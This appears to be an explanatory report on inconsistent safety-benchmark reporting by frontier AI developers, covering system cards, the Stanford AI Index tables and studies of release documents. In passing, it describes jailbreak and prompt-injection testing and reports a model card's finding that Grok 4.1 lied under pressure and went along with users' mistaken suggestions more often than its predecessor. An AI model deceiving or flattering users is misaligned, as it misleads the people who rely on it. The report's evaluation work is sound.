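# Inconsistent reporting of safety and responsible-AI benchmarks by frontier AI developers

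## What developers publish about safety and when two results can be compared

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When they release a model, they also publish test results. Some results concern capability, such as how well the model writes code or answers science questions. Others concern safety, such as whether the model refuses to help with a crime, repeats stereotypes, invents facts, or could help someone make a weapon. Most developers report capability on a common group of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so a buyer can compare two models. But each developer largely picks its own safety tests, as the tables in the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, show. As a result, outsiders can seldom tell which of two models is safer.

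Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, observe that people choosing a model commonly rely on the developer's reported results instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a score takes no computing power. They also note that under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators use benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk.

### Release documents and the model card

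A release document is anything a developer publishes about a model at or near launch. The launch post is the most widely read kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers price, speed and scientific achievements as well as safety. Technical reports describe how a developer built a model and how it performs. Model cards and system cards report test results, intended uses and known limits. A system card is meant to cover the model together with the software around it, but in practice model cards and system cards are much alike.

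The model card began at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell and colleagues (2019) proposed that every trained model should come with a short standard record under nine headings, including basic facts about the model, its intended uses, metrics, training and test data, ethical questions and known caveats. The proposal was meant to let people compare candidate models on fairness and ethics as well as on the usual performance metrics, and it called for results broken down by group. Its two worked examples were small, single-purpose systems, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) puts the intended length at a page or two and notes that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the person who fills it in, which is still a weakness.

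Model cards are now common, but many say little about safety testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specific to safety. Many of the safety sections gave only general warnings that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. How much a card covered safety depended on which company wrote it, and the model's popularity made no measurable difference. Cards for frontier models can be long. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) gives that card's length as 212 pages.

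### What a current safety section contains

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, is a typical example. It starts with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which dangers require which safeguards. Under that policy, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel weapons. Anthropic also assesses whether the model could substitute for its research staff and how likely it is to cause catastrophe by acting in unintended ways. The card then covers tests of hacking ability.

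The next part covers safeguards and harmlessness, which is closer to what most people mean by a safe chatbot. Anthropic measures how often the model responds harmlessly to a single bad request, whether its responses stay harmless over a long conversation, and how it handles child safety, mental health, elections and politics. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In long conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Another part covers the model as an agent, taking actions such as running code. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

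All these passages in the card's summary make comparisons with Anthropic's own models (Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1). A customer choosing between Claude and a rival can learn from them whether Claude has improved, but nothing about the rival. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

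### Three families of tests

The word "safety" in a system card covers quite different kinds of tests, and a reader who groups them together will compare results that have no common scale.

Responsible-AI benchmarks measure truthfulness, bias, toxicity, resistance to misuse and similar properties, using fixed tasks that outsiders can usually run. BBQ uses questions about people from different social groups to measure how often a model relies on stereotypes. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions with one right answer. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, usually scored by attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that get a model to do what it should not. Because the tasks are fixed, one benchmark can test several companies' models. For example, on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes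 its system cards, Anthropic (2026) plots its models against other developers' on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or web page. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American government institutes for AI testing.

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone cause serious harm with chemical, biological or cyber weapons. A high score indicates greater danger. Because the tests are meant to show what the model could do, testers often want it to be as cooperative as possible. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training. The result is usually a judgment about whether the model has reached a threshold, and each company defines its own thresholds. OpenAI has levels named High and Critical, while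 Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models reach Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. Readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether a model rated High is more dangerous than one rated CB-1.

The remaining family consists of developers' private tests and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company finds a failure in one model, builds a fixed set of tasks around it, and tracks the score over later generations. In a similar test, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Private tests can probe models more closely than public benchmarks, because their makers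 know where earlier models went wrong and can keep the tasks out of training data. But a score on a test that nobody else holds can be compared only with scores from the same company's models. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that much safety testing remains in-house. Other developers can use a private test if its owner releases it, as Anthropic did with its test of political even-handedness.

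### Five conditions for a comparison

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks what AI safety tests measure and which claims those measurements support, two questions she learned to ask of biology papers. Test results support the claim that one developer's model is safer than another's only if both developers covered the same risk, used the same benchmark, ran it under matching settings, tested the versions of their models that they released, and reported the uncertainty of their scores. If an early condition in this list fails, the later ones are irrelevant.

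Developers often don't report on the same risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has headings for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and political bias. The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations, and two tests, HealthBench and MentalHealthBench. Both documents cover mental health, so a comparison might be possible there. When only one developer reports on a risk, readers cannot tell whether the other tested for it and found no problem or did not test for it.

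Two tests of the same risk can also give very different numbers. Anthropic reports two evaluations of prompt injection for Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1 percent of cases. In a separate evaluation, which used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is the success rate within 15 attempts and the second is the rate per attempt. If two rival companies had each published one of these figures, the press would have reported that one model was much safer, even though both figures describe the same model. Public benchmarks also let outsiders check developers' claims. Epoch AI, the research organisation that wrote *Why benchmarking is hard*, runs such checks. In a separate analysis, it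 found that most developers' reported scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, were close to its own.

Test settings are everything besides the questions that affects a score: the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on, and who or what grades the answers. Epoch AI looked at how four public code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question version of that test. Each words the prompt differently, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has made public, under different prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. Epoch AI notes that with so few questions these differences were not statistically significant, and that repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

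Settings have a larger effect on the results of agents, and the effect is harder to attribute to chance. One such setting is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI's solution is to compare all models on one standard scaffold, though this may not show what a model can do inside its developer's own product.

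Safety scores also depend on the test setting. Anthropic runs its even-handedness test, 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, both through the API that software developers use and on claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2 percent through the API and 95.7 percent on claude.ai. If a rival published a single score without naming the setting, that score could be above or below Sonnet 5's only because of a system prompt. The setting can also reverse the ranking of two models. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view less often than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4 against 45.7 percent) but more often on claude.ai (60.2 against 52.9 percent).

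A safety score may also describe a different model from the one customers use. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. For the 5.1 generation, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, so those scores describe a product that most customers don't use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR received an early version with stronger AI research abilities than the one Anthropic released. OpenAI made a late change to the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline. A score from before such a change would describe a model that no customer used.

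The last item on the list is uncertainty, which can be substantial when a test has few questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 77 percent on 198 questions, that is about 3 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 71 to 83 percent. The whole range that Epoch AI saw for gpt-oss fits inside that interval. Safety tests are often no larger. Anthropic's single-request test on elections has 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.33 percent of the legitimate requests, which is one request. It handled all 300 harmful requests safely, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent, or as many as 10,000 failures per million such requests.

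According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic now advises developers to publish statistical uncertainty and the test configuration so that others can reproduce a result. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also covers such details.

### Two simple measures

Researchers who study reporting habits often start with whether developers used the same benchmark, the condition for comparison that is easiest to count. Most of what follows needs only two measures. The first is the share of filled cells in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The second is the overlap between two developers' lists, which is the number of benchmarks both report divided by the number at least one reports.

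Take an invented case. Developer A reports BBQ and TruthfulQA. Developer B reports BBQ, HarmBench and SimpleQA.

| | BBQ | TruthfulQA | HarmBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | score | score | none | none |
| Developer B | score | none | score | score |

Five of the table's eight cells (62.5 percent) hold a score. The two lists have one of the four tests in common, BBQ, for an overlap of 25 percent.

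The share of filled cells and the overlap can give different results. If A and B each report two of the four tests, half the table is filled whichever tests they pick, but the overlap is 100 percent if they pick the same two and zero if they have none in common. The share of filled cells also depends on which benchmarks the table includes. In the original example, adding a fifth benchmark that neither developer reports lowers the share from 62.5 to 50 percent, with no change in what anyone published. Overlap can fall when a developer reports more. If B adds a fifth test that A does not report, the overlap drops from 25 to 20 percent, although the two models are exactly as comparable as before.

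Both measures record only whether a score exists, not how the developer got it. Even a full table could mix API scores with chatbot scores, or scores from early versions with scores from released ones, in the same column. The measures are best treated as an upper limit on how much an outsider can compare.

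## The Stanford AI Index tables of 2024 and 2026

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index. Since 2024, each edition's chapter on responsible AI has contained two tables, one of capability benchmarks and one of responsible-AI benchmarks. Both have a column for each model and a tick wherever the developer published a score. Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, calls the 2024 edition one of the first publications to point out that developers had no standard set of safety benchmarks.

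In every edition, the capability table has a much larger share of its cells filled than the responsible-AI table. But the size of the gap, and whether it is growing, depend on which tests the Index lists and which documents its compilers read.

### The 2024 tables

Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, checked which of nine general benchmarks and five responsible-AI benchmarks five developers had reported for one flagship model each: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The general benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Codex HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had scores on all nine general benchmarks, Gemini on seven, GPT-4 on six and Claude 2 on four. In total, the developers reported 35 of 45 possible scores,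 or 78 percent.

In the responsible-AI table, 9 of 25 cells (36 percent) have a tick. Llama 2 has three, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini have two each, and Mistral 7B has none. Mistral AI had, however, published a score for every capability test on the list. Three of the five developers reported TruthfulQA, and no other test has more than two ticks.

The five tests cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity and bias. RealToxicityPrompts gives the model the opening of a sentence and scores how offensive the continuation is. ToxiGen also measures toxic output, using statements about minority groups. BOLD prompts the model with text about people of different professions, genders, races or religions and compares the continuations.

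BBQ tests for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In an invented example, an 80-year-old and a 22-year-old are outside a supermarket, trying to book a taxi on a phone, and the question asks who could not work the app. The model can choose the older person, the younger person or "not enough information", which is the right answer because nothing in the scene settles the question. A longer version might add that the 22-year-old had never used a taxi app and gave up. The right answer is then the 22-year-old, and a model that still picks the 80-year-old has let a stereotype override the text. A developer would get the same tick for publishing plain accuracy on BBQ as for publishing a measure of how far the wrong answers lean towards the stereotype.

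A tick helps an outsider compare two models only if both have one in the same row. A test that *k* developers report allows *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so TruthfulQA, with three developers, allows three. The other four tests share six ticks, with no more than two each, which allows two or three more. The total is five or six of a possible 50 (ten pairs of developers on five tests). The capability table allows between 51 and 57 of a possible 90. It is about twice as full as the responsible-AI table, but allows roughly five times the share of possible comparisons.

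Developers did not report these tests in proportion to how often papers mentioned them. Reuel also counted the papers that mentioned each test in 2023, finding 369 for TruthfulQA, 319 for RealToxicityPrompts, 104 for ToxiGen, 93 for BOLD and 75 for BBQ. Nearly as many papers mentioned RealToxicityPrompts as TruthfulQA, yet no more than two of the five developers published a score on it.

### A new list in 2025 and 2026

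The 2025 edition covered seven models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5, xAI's Grok-2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Only BBQ remained from the 2024 list of responsible-AI tests, and the other tests were new. Reuel wrote that TruthfulQA had "struggled to gain traction" among AI developers and researchers, although a year earlier it had been the only test on the list that most of the developers reported.

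Eight tests were added alongside BBQ, including HarmBench and SimpleQA. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, and Toxic WildChat uses harmful requests from real chatbot conversations. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles in which an AI agent must break into a system to find hidden text. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword, and in MakeMePay it tries to get the other to hand over money.

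The two OpenAI models each had scores on six of the nine benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 had one each, and Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 had none.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) covers the same nine tests for seven newer models. Only five cells in its table have a tick. Claude Opus 4.5 has three, GPT-5.2 has one (StrongREJECT) and Mistral 3 Large has one. The columns for Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 are empty. No other developer reported StrongREJECT, so only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could have a test in common. The table therefore allows at most one head-to-head comparison on one test, out of a possible 189 (21 pairs of models on nine tests).

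The capability table for the same seven models has 36 of 63 cells filled. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have results for eight of the nine tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 has six, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large have three each. Grok 4.1 has none.

| Edition | Models | Capability cells filled | Responsible-AI cells filled | Responsible-AI tests per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 1.8 |
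| 2025 | 7 | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) | 2.4 |
| 2026 | 7 | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 0.7 |

### Why the tables do not show a trend

Models in the 2024 table had scores on an average of 1.8 responsible-AI tests. That average rose to 2.4 in the 2025 table and then fell (last column). The share of filled cells fell throughout, from 36 to 27 to 8 percent (fourth column). The first drop happened because the list grew from five tests to nine, so it doesn't show that developers were giving up on public safety benchmarks. If the 2024 list had contained four more tests that nobody reported, its share would have been 20 percent instead of 36.

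The lists also differ in subject. All five tests in the 2024 list concern whether what a model says is true, offensive or prejudiced, while four of the nine later tests (WMDP, Cybench, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay) measure dangerous capabilities. The later list can't be filled in for the earlier models, because all five came out in 2023 and Stanford HAI dates at least six of the nine tests to 2024. Only the BBQ row allows a like-for-like comparison between 2024 and 2026. At most two of five developers reported BBQ in 2024, and at most two of seven did in 2026, when the only possible reports were for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large.

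The 2025 and 2026 tables are easier to compare because both cover the same nine tests and list seven models each. The number of ticks drops from 17 to 5, and almost all of the drop comes from OpenAI, which had twelve ticks across two models in 2025 and one in 2026. All the other developers together went from five to four. OpenAI's drop is partly due to the Index giving it two columns in 2025 and one in 2026. The rest reflects a real change in what OpenAI publishes, although its recent system cards include many safety tests of other kinds.

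The Index also updates its two lists unevenly. Between 2025 and 2026 it dropped two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, from its capability list. It added a newer edition of AIME, the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, the agent test τ²-bench and the very hard general exam HLE. The responsible-AI list did not change. Developers stop reporting old tests in both fields, so a list that is kept up to date will have fewer gaps than one that is not. The 2026 table therefore partly measures whether developers still report the safety tests that were current in 2024.

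Stanford HAI has other evidence that companies disclosed less in 2025. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index covers training data, computing power and effects after release, so the drop doesn't show whether companies reported safety benchmarks less often.

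### Three release documents against the 2026 table

The empty Grok 4.1 column is the oddest part of the 2026 tables. It would mean that xAI released a frontier model without reporting scores on any of nine common capability tests or nine safety tests. This seems to be right for capability. The model card includes none of the nine capability tests, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* describes xAI promoting the model on tests of emotional intelligence and creative writing.

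Grok 4.1's column in the safety table is empty by mistake. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published alongside the model, gives scores on three of the nine listed tests. On WMDP, the Thinking version of Grok 4.1 answered 87 percent of the biology questions correctly and 84 percent of both the chemistry and the cyber questions. It solved 39 percent of the Cybench puzzles and won none of its MakeMeSay games. Grok 4.1 should therefore have three ticks, the same number as Claude Opus 4.5, so Stanford HAI's statement that only Claude Opus 4.5 reports more than two of the tests is wrong. xAI published results for more of the Index's safety tests than its capability tests, the reverse of the usual pattern.

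One possible cause is that the compilers used different kinds of documents for different models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has scores on only one of the nine capability tests, a version of MMLU translated into 14 languages. The Index has eight capability ticks for that model, so at least seven must come from another document, presumably the launch post. If the compilers also relied on the launch post for Grok 4.1 and did not open the model card, they would have missed the safety scores in the card.

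The single tick for GPT-5.2 has a different problem. OpenAI describes its StrongREJECT test as an adaptation of the academic one. OpenAI inserts a known jailbreak into harmful requests from its own tests, and its own automated graders judge the responses against its own policies. It also removed every example that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. GPT-5.2 Thinking responded safely to the remaining examples 97.5 percent of the time.

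The filtering alone means that figure can't be compared with a score on the full set. Suppose the original had 1,000 examples, OpenAI's models handled 800 of them safely every time, and GPT-5.2 failed on 5 of the other 200. It would score 97.5 percent on the filtered set and 99.5 percent on the full set. A rival model that scored 98 percent on the full set would look slightly safer than GPT-5.2 despite failing four times as often.

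Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions none of the nine tests in its text. Google's results table for the model gives a score of 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, but the Index leaves Gemini 3's SimpleQA cell blank. The same table gives a score on MMMLU, the multilingual version of MMLU. The Index would accept that score because it merges MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU into one row, as it does GPQA and GPQA-Diamond. None of the responsible-AI rows combines variants in this way, yet the Index still gave OpenAI a tick for its heavily altered version of StrongREJECT.

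So the Index has no consistent rule for variants, and the choice of rule changes the result. The next table counts the three models again under a stricter rule and a looser one, and keeps the Index's other four columns unchanged.

| What earns a tick | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the Index printed it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| Only the listed test itself | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 of 63 (11%) |
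| The listed test or a close variant | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 of 63 (14%) |

The strict rule reverses the order of OpenAI and xAI, and the loose one nearly doubles the total. A consistent rule would also change the capability table. If the Index gave each version of MMLU and GPQA its own row, that table would have 84 cells. If every developer had reported only one version of each benchmark, 43 percent of those cells would be ticked instead of 57 percent. The ratio of capability to safety reporting falls from about seven to one in the printed tables to about four to one under either rule.

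Under the loose rule, the responsible-AI table would still need 27 more ticks to match the capability table. That would require the Index to be wrong about 27 of the 32 blank cells in the four columns that this recount left alone. A few more oversights like the one with Grok 4.1 are quite possible, but not that many.

A more serious objection is that the list omits two public biology tests that all three companies used. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, asks difficult questions about laboratory problems, and LAB-Bench is a group of tests of practical biology research. xAI reported scores on the virology test and on three parts of LAB-Bench, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has results on both. OpenAI used 350 virology questions from SecureBio, very probably the same test, since OpenAI and xAI quote the same expert score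 for comparison (22.1 percent). OpenAI also rewrote 108 questions from one part of LAB-Bench.

If the Index added a row for each of these tests, the three models would gain six ticks under the loose rule, and the table would have 15 of 77 cells filled, or 19 percent. More importantly, it would show several tests that rival companies have in common.

Even so, the scores would not be directly comparable. xAI used only the virology questions that need no images, while OpenAI used the version with images. OpenAI also changed its 108 LAB-Bench questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make them harder. xAI's MakeMeSay score also depends on the model that Grok 4.1 had to trick, an older and smaller Grok, and could be very different with another opponent.

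### What could explain the gaps

A developer with an empty cell may still have run safety tests. In 2024, all five developers mentioned further internal tests, including Mistral AI, whose column had no ticks. The 2025 and 2026 editions make the same point, and Stanford HAI adds that companies rarely disclose this work in a form that outsiders can compare.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 has some counterpart to seven of the nine tests on the Index's list, all but the manipulation tests MakeMeSay and MakeMePay. It includes OpenAI's own tests of harmful requests in 11 categories, false statements in everyday conversations and gender stereotypes, along with a set of public hacking challenges. xAI tested refusals on several thousand of its own prompts in six languages.

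Google DeepMind reports its main automated safety tests only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One result changed by −10.4 percent, but without the starting rate a reader can't tell how often either model fails. Such results can be hard to compare even within a company. Google DeepMind warns that improvements to its tests mean the new figures are not directly comparable with those in its earlier model cards. xAI discovered that its previous cards had mistakenly covered only the English prompts, so its older refusal scores can't serve as a baseline.

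Reuel offered three possible reasons for the inconsistent reporting. Existing benchmarks may become saturated, with most models scoring too well for the tests to distinguish between them. New benchmarks may keep appearing without clear standards for reporting them. Developers may also choose the tests that make their models look good. The tables contain only ticks, so they can't show whether a test was saturated or whether a missing score was bad, but the release documents provide some evidence.

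There is good evidence that saturation is one reason developers don't report some benchmarks. OpenAI gave it as the reason for filtering StrongREJECT and for replacing its older internal tests of harmful requests with harder ones. Google DeepMind stopped using several cybersecurity tests because they added little to what its main benchmark already measured. But models still had plenty of room to improve on some tests that the Index lists. Grok 4.1 failed more than 60 percent of the Cybench puzzles, and Google's model missed more than a quarter of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, so saturation can't be the reason that so few developers report those two. xAI kept using WMDP although Grok 4.1 already scored far above the human baselines for biology and chemistry. The contents list of xAI's later *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still includes the test.

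Capability tests become saturated too, and the Index has replaced most of those on its list. Of the nine general benchmarks listed in 2024, only MMLU remains, now merged with its successors. (ARC-AGI-2 is unrelated to the ARC Challenge on the 2024 list.) But many developers replaced the old capability tests with the same new ones, while their choices of safety tests diverged. Saturation can explain why developers drop a test, but not why they don't settle on the same replacement.

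The lack of reporting standards fits this pattern better, and cybersecurity is the clearest example. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported Cybench. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported a private selection of public hacking challenges, simulated networks of its own, and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of attacks on websites. It ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of technical problems. Google DeepMind used a benchmark it had built itself. xAI then switched tests, and the cyber section of the Grok 4.5 card lists CyberGym and HackerBench. Each company may have had good reasons for its choices, but none was required to keep using the same test or to run it in the same form as a competitor.

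Stanford HAI also suggests that some properties are hard to score universally. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for medical diagnosis. This reasonably explains the lack of agreement on bias, but it is a much weaker explanation for refusals and jailbreaks, which apply to any chatbot. Only one of the seven developers has a tick for StrongREJECT. Stanford HAI notes that developers vary widely in whether and how they report such tests.

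Selective reporting is the most damaging of the possible explanations and the hardest to check. Developers do publish some unflattering results. According to xAI's model card, Grok 4.1 Thinking lied under pressure more often than Grok 4 (49 against 43 percent) and more often went along with users' mistaken suggestions (19 against 7 percent). When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and required answers in a strict format, GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to answer 88.8 percent of the time, against 34.3 percent for its predecessor. But these figures compare each model with an earlier one from the same company, so they do not show whether a developer would publish a poor result on a test where its competitors had done well.

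Testing whether developers report selectively would require the scores they left out. Outside researchers could run the listed tests on all seven models and see whether companies tend to do worse on the tests they don't report. Projects such as HELM Safety, in which outsiders run one set of safety tests on many models, already produce some of these scores. Interviews with the people who write release documents would also provide evidence, particularly about motives. If the unreported scores were about as good as the reported ones, selective reporting would look unlikely, and the case for blaming missing standards would be much stronger.

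## What model release reports leave out

The AI Index tables cover at most seven models at a time and a fixed list of tests, so they can show that a result is missing, but not what developers tend to omit across hundreds of releases, or why. Two larger studies help answer those questions. In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release documents on how much they reported about a model's social impact, and interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results on 857 models from nine Chinese companies and released its count in October 2026.

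### How the study of 186 release documents worked

Reuel and colleagues drew their candidate models from existing lists, including the Hugging Face repository and a report by the consultancy Concordia AI on AI safety in China. Between July and October 2025 they searched each developer's website for technical reports, model cards, system cards, blog posts and press releases, and found 186 documents released with a model. They also collected 248 sources that appeared after release, of which outsiders alone wrote 211 and developers alone wrote 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside rivals' models.

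They scored each document on seven subjects, which they took from a 2023 classification by Solaiman and colleagues:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence
- disparate performance, meaning that the model works worse for some groups than for others
- environmental costs
- privacy, including whether the model leaks personal information from its training data
- financial costs
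- the pay and working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content

Bias, such as assuming that every nurse is a woman, is easy to confuse with disparate performance, such as giving worse medical answers to questions in a regional dialect. Solaiman's classification also includes effects on society, such as growing inequality or loss of trust, but Reuel and colleagues left these out because nobody can measure them before people start using a model.

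The study covers little about dangerous capabilities. It excludes reports by METR, the British government's AI institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, because they deal with topics such as biosecurity. A developer could therefore report at length on biological weapons and still score zero on all seven of the study's subjects. Of the nine tests on the AI Index's current responsible-AI list, BBQ (bias) and Toxic WildChat (sensitive content) fit those subjects most easily.

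Each document received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject:

| Score | What the document contains | Invented example for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check our model for bias." |
| 2 | A result with little explanation | "Our model scores 91 percent on BBQ." |
| 3 | A result with enough detail to interpret it | The same score, with the version of BBQ, the prompts and the scoring method |

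For environmental and financial costs, the scorers looked for information on hardware and resource use instead of benchmark results. One person scored most items, with spot checks, and two people independently scored a subset of 390. The scale measures detail, not quality, so a full account of a badly designed test gets a 3. The averages are also ambiguous, since an average of 1 could mean that every developer made a vague remark, or that a third of them reported fully and the rest wrote nothing.

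### Which subjects developers leave out

Reuel and colleagues print the average scores for each quarter. Weighting each quarter by its number of models gives these averages for the whole set of 186 documents:

| Subject | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.91 |
| Disparate performance | 0.72 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 |
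| Privacy | 0.28 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 |
| All seven | 0.56 |

Even sensitive content, the best-covered subject, averages less than a vague mention. Only 15 of the 186 documents (8.06 percent) mention the people who label data and moderate content.

The averages for individual developers vary widely. The table below shows seven of the 16 that the study lists, with three of the subjects.

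| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral AI | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The last column is not a safety ranking. DeepSeek is ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic largely because it writes more about financial costs, where it scores 1.4 against their 0.24 and 0.22. It scores lower than both on bias and sensitive content, the categories closest to what a safety section usually covers. The averages also include old models, so documents a company wrote years ago can still raise its score.

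The study found only modest and inconsistent differences between kinds of organisation. Universities averaged 0.77 on their release documents, companies and non-profits 0.56 each, and government bodies 0.36. Universities and non-profits reported more on environmental impact than the others. Scores for sensitive content were fairly even across regions, while scores for disparate performance varied a lot.

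Open weights, which anyone can download, don't guarantee fuller reporting either. Meta and Mistral AI have both released many open models, yet Meta's average score is more than three times Mistral AI's. Several groups known for open models, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), scored well above OpenAI and Anthropic on reporting environmental costs but lower on reporting bias. Outsiders can run their own bias tests on published weights, but they can learn much less from the weights about how much electricity the training used, so the developer has to provide that information.

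### Whether reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on bias and environmental costs. The table groups their quarterly figures by year to show the size of the change, and leaves out the ten models from before 2022.

| Year of release | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
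| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

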